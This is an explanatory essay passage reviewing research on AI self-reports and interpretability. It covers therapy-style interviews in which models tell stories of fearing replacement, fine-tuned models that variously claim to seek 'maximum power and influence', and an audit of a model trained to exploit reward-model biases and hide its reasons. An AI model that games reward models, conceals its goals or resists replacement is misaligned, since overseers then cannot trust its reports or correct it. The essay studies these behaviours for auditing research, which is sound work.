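In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), Afshin Khadangi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients for up to four weeks. They asked the models questions a therapist might ask about early years, relationships and fears, then gave them questionnaires that clinicians use to screen people for psychiatric conditions.

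Grok and especially Gemini produced life stories that described training on internet text as a chaotic childhood, correction of the model's answers as a strict upbringing, and safety testing as abuse. The stories also included a lasting fear of making mistakes and of being replaced, similar to the fears of the man who drops his friends. By the cut-offs used for people, all three models scored in the range for several disorders. Anthropic's Claude declined the role of client.

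Khadangi and colleagues thought the models' stories were too consistent across different questions to be mere role-play. They called the pattern "synthetic psychopathology" but didn't claim that the models feel anything. Andrey Kormilitzin, who studies AI in health care at the University of Oxford, disagreed with their interpretation, telling *Nature* that the answers came from the many therapy transcripts in the training data and didn't reveal hidden states.

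Coherence within one conversation is weak evidence against his view. A model's input for each answer includes its earlier answers, and it has learned to continue a text consistently. Once it has described a harsh childhood, a later answer about fear of punishment is hardly independent evidence. Stories that recur in separate conversations are harder to dismiss, but developers train their models to have a fairly stable manner, and all the models' training data includes similar accounts of how companies build them.

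The format of the questions also affected the scores. When the researchers presented a whole questionnaire at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave answers that indicated few symptoms. They scored worse when they received the same items one by one in a therapy setting. If a stable inner condition underlies the scores, at least one of these formats measures it badly.

Some of the material in the stories is true, since developers do correct their models and try to break their safeguards. But a model can learn this from public descriptions of AI training, so knowing it is not evidence that the model was harmed by it. The causal claim is the doubtful part, as it was with the new baby. One could check it by giving the same interviews to models whose developers had never attacked them in testing. If those models also told stories of abuse, the testing would be a poor explanation for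 the stories.

### Asking the same question twenty times

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models contradict themselves. They asked each model 175 questions, 20 times each, starting a new conversation every time so that the model had no earlier answers to agree with. Another AI model then sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Two answers counted as incompatible if nobody could sincerely endorse both.

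A model can give contradictory answers without being confused, because a question may have several reasonable readings or the model may have no preference and pick at random. Graham and colleagues therefore chose short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously good answer. They let models reply in their own words, so a model that called a question unclear every time would count as consistent.

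They measured the spread of positions by entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of the 20 answers that take position k, and eᴴ is the effective number of positions. This number is 1 if all the answers agree, 2 if they split evenly between two positions, and about 1.2 if 19 agree and one differs.

The well-known models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06. Models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow set of examples) did worse. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code without saying so had an entropy of 0.89, or about 2.4 positions per question. Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for dangerous ones and have described them as having harmful goals or a new persona.

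When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model whether it had goals its developers hadn't intended, it answered once that it strove for "maximum power and influence" and another time that it wanted "to make the world a better place", even if that meant breaking the rules. Asked how it differed from an ordinary assistant, it once mentioned generating malware, which was close to accurate, and once claimed to be designed for writing romance. Another model, which earlier researchers had reported as adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?"

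An evaluator who sampled only one answer could have written an alarming report if it was the answer about power, or a reassuring report if it was the one about a better world, without knowing how the model answered at other times. Each answer may have accurately described whatever was steering the model in that conversation, but if so, the model as a whole has no single goal.

The insecure-code model and one trained on reward hacks also got worse at school-level maths problems. Their scores fell from 94% to 78% and 74% respectively, so some of their inconsistency may come from general damage. Other fine-tuned models were inconsistent but did not get worse at maths. When the researchers mixed ordinary examples into the training of two models with a political slant, consistency returned to normal, though they ran only a few such trials.

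Their test can expose false self-reports but can't certify true ones. If Claude described carrying the 1 all 20 times, it would score perfectly.

### Self-reports that were right

Some models describe themselves accurately. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two gambles, without naming it. Models trained on the risky choices then described themselves as inclined to take risks, and a model trained to write insecure code gave its own code low marks for security. Graham and colleagues point out that such questions ask for a single number from 0 to 100, and that the same kind of model gives far more erratic answers when it has to describe itself in words. Both findings can be true, since a model's self-descriptions may tend in the right direction on average even if many of them are wrong.

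Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues ran a language-model version of the study in which people reported how much they had cared about each feature of a home. They trained GPT-4o to make choices about things like flats and holidays using random weights for each attribute, which it could not have learned from its earlier training. When they asked how much it cared about each attribute, its answers tracked the weights it had learned. Further training on accurate reports also made its reports about other choices more accurate.

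In another 2025 study, Jack Lindsey recorded a model's internal pattern for a concept, inserted it during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best setting, and almost never claimed to notice one when nothing had been inserted. This success rate is low, but a model could not easily reach it by relying on other people's descriptions of AI.

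In all of these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer because they had put it into the model. The results show that training and internal states can affect what a model reports about itself, but they don't show which of its other reports to believe. Nobody has checked life stories like those in *When AI Takes the Couch* against a known answer.

### What a label on an internal feature claims

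If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can examine its internal workings instead. There they find large arrays of numbers rather than sentences, and they have to decide what the numbers represent.

Lindsey and colleagues built a second, more readable model that approximately reproduces the original. Its parts are called features, and each is active on some pieces of text and not others. Researchers label a feature, for example as "Texas" or "ends in 5", after looking at the text on which it is most active. The label is an interpretation that depends on which examples they look at. The "6 plus 9" feature, for instance, is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. Somebody who had seen only that table might have labelled the feature "observation times".

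People can find meaning in a network's features even when there's little to find. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied a popular method for extracting features to networks with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automatic procedure for rating how well features can be explained gave these features scores similar to those of features from trained networks. A readable label for a feature is therefore poor evidence of a mechanism unless somebody has checked that the same procedure gives worse labels where there is no mechanism.

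Interventions provide a stronger test. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and activated those labelled "California", the output changed to "Sacramento". Random damage might have prevented the output "Austin", but it is very unlikely to have produced "Sacramento". The researchers had also chosen their labels before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust a label to fit the results.

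When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit", became active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. Changing these features at that point changed the couplet's final word. The same change at any other point in the text, which served as a control, had no effect. This fits the claim that the model planned the rhyme at the end of the first line, and makes it less likely that just any strong disturbance would have changed the word.

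These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Even then, it captures only a small part of what happens. Their readable model can also reach an answer by steps the original doesn't use. In tests of how Claude decides that it doesn't know something, some interventions didn't have the effects expected from the diagram, and others worked only when the researchers pushed features far beyond their normal levels.

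### Several circuits for one behaviour

A careful investigator might still expect to find *the* mechanism eventually. Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks so small that they could examine every possible part. They trained the networks on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There is more than one way to compute it:

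(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both formulas give the same output for every input, so behaviour can't distinguish them. Méloux and colleagues asked whether examining the inside of the network could.

The researchers searched for circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. A single small network could contain dozens of circuits that did this perfectly, and a single circuit could have hundreds of logical interpretations. The researchers also started with candidate formulas and looked for places in the network whose states matched each formula's steps, even when they swapped in states from other inputs. More than one formula passed this test, and one formula could match several places.

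Results from very small networks show that a circuit can reproduce a behaviour, and even pass some causal tests, without being the only one that does. Interpreting a network's internal workings therefore involves an ambiguity similar to the one Armstrong and Mindermann proved for behaviour. It is less severe, because interventions rule out many candidate explanations. Nobody knows how far these results apply to large language models.

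Some of these rival explanations may be compatible. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude reached "Austin" partly through "Texas" and partly through a direct link from "Dallas". Two people who each discovered one of these routes could both be right, as Freud thought analysts could be when a symptom had several partial causes, but either would be wrong to present one route as the whole explanation.

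Méloux and colleagues suggest that for some purposes an explanation may not have to be unique, so long as it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. That seems reasonable for an engineer correcting a known fault. It is less reassuring to someone worried about a hidden goal, since two explanations can fit every test so far and still make different predictions about a new situation.

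### An audit with a known answer

Testing whether investigators can uncover a model's hidden goal requires a model known to have one. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model on invented documents describing the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to, for example, recipes that include chocolate and poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and not to reveal its reasons. It then began to exploit other biases from the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

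Four teams who didn't know the objective had up to three days to investigate the model. Three could inspect its internal workings and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as an ordinary customer does, and didn't find it. One team is too few to show that messages alone can't reveal the objective, but the result fits the rest of the evidence on self-report, since the model had learned to conceal what the team was looking for.

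The successful teams combined several methods, including examining the model's features, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and searching the training data. The task was easier because that data contained documents that spelled out the biases. No such documents would exist for a goal that developed by accident from millions of ordinary examples. The researchers also compared eight auditing techniques in a follow-up study, but they already knew what they were looking for.

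Lindsey and colleagues, who also knew the model's objective, later examined the same model. One feature representing the reward-model biases was active in all 100 short user-assistant exchanges they tried, but in only one when they removed the dialogue format. A feature active in every exchange can't by itself explain why the model did one thing rather than another, just as seeing houses every day couldn't explain Grünbaum's dream. They therefore suppressed the features related to these biases and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

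| Behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Telling someone who asked about law schools to call 911 | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the same person to vote | 56% | 0% |

In the chocolate example, by contrast, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", which fits its hidden objective. But most of the influence came from features for things like herbs, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. The objective still made some difference, because suppressing it changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who had correctly identified the objective and used it to explain this answer would have mistaken what was mostly a habit for the pursuit of a goal.

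With an ordinary model, nobody could tell the auditors whether they were right. They might miss a hidden goal, or they might report one because it made a good story about a model that had behavioral tendencies but no such goal. The exercise by Marks and colleagues doesn't show how often auditors would make the second mistake, because its teams investigated only one model, which did have a hidden objective. Researchers could estimate the rate by giving teams a mix of models, some with a planted goal and some without, and counting how often the teams report a goal in a model that has none.
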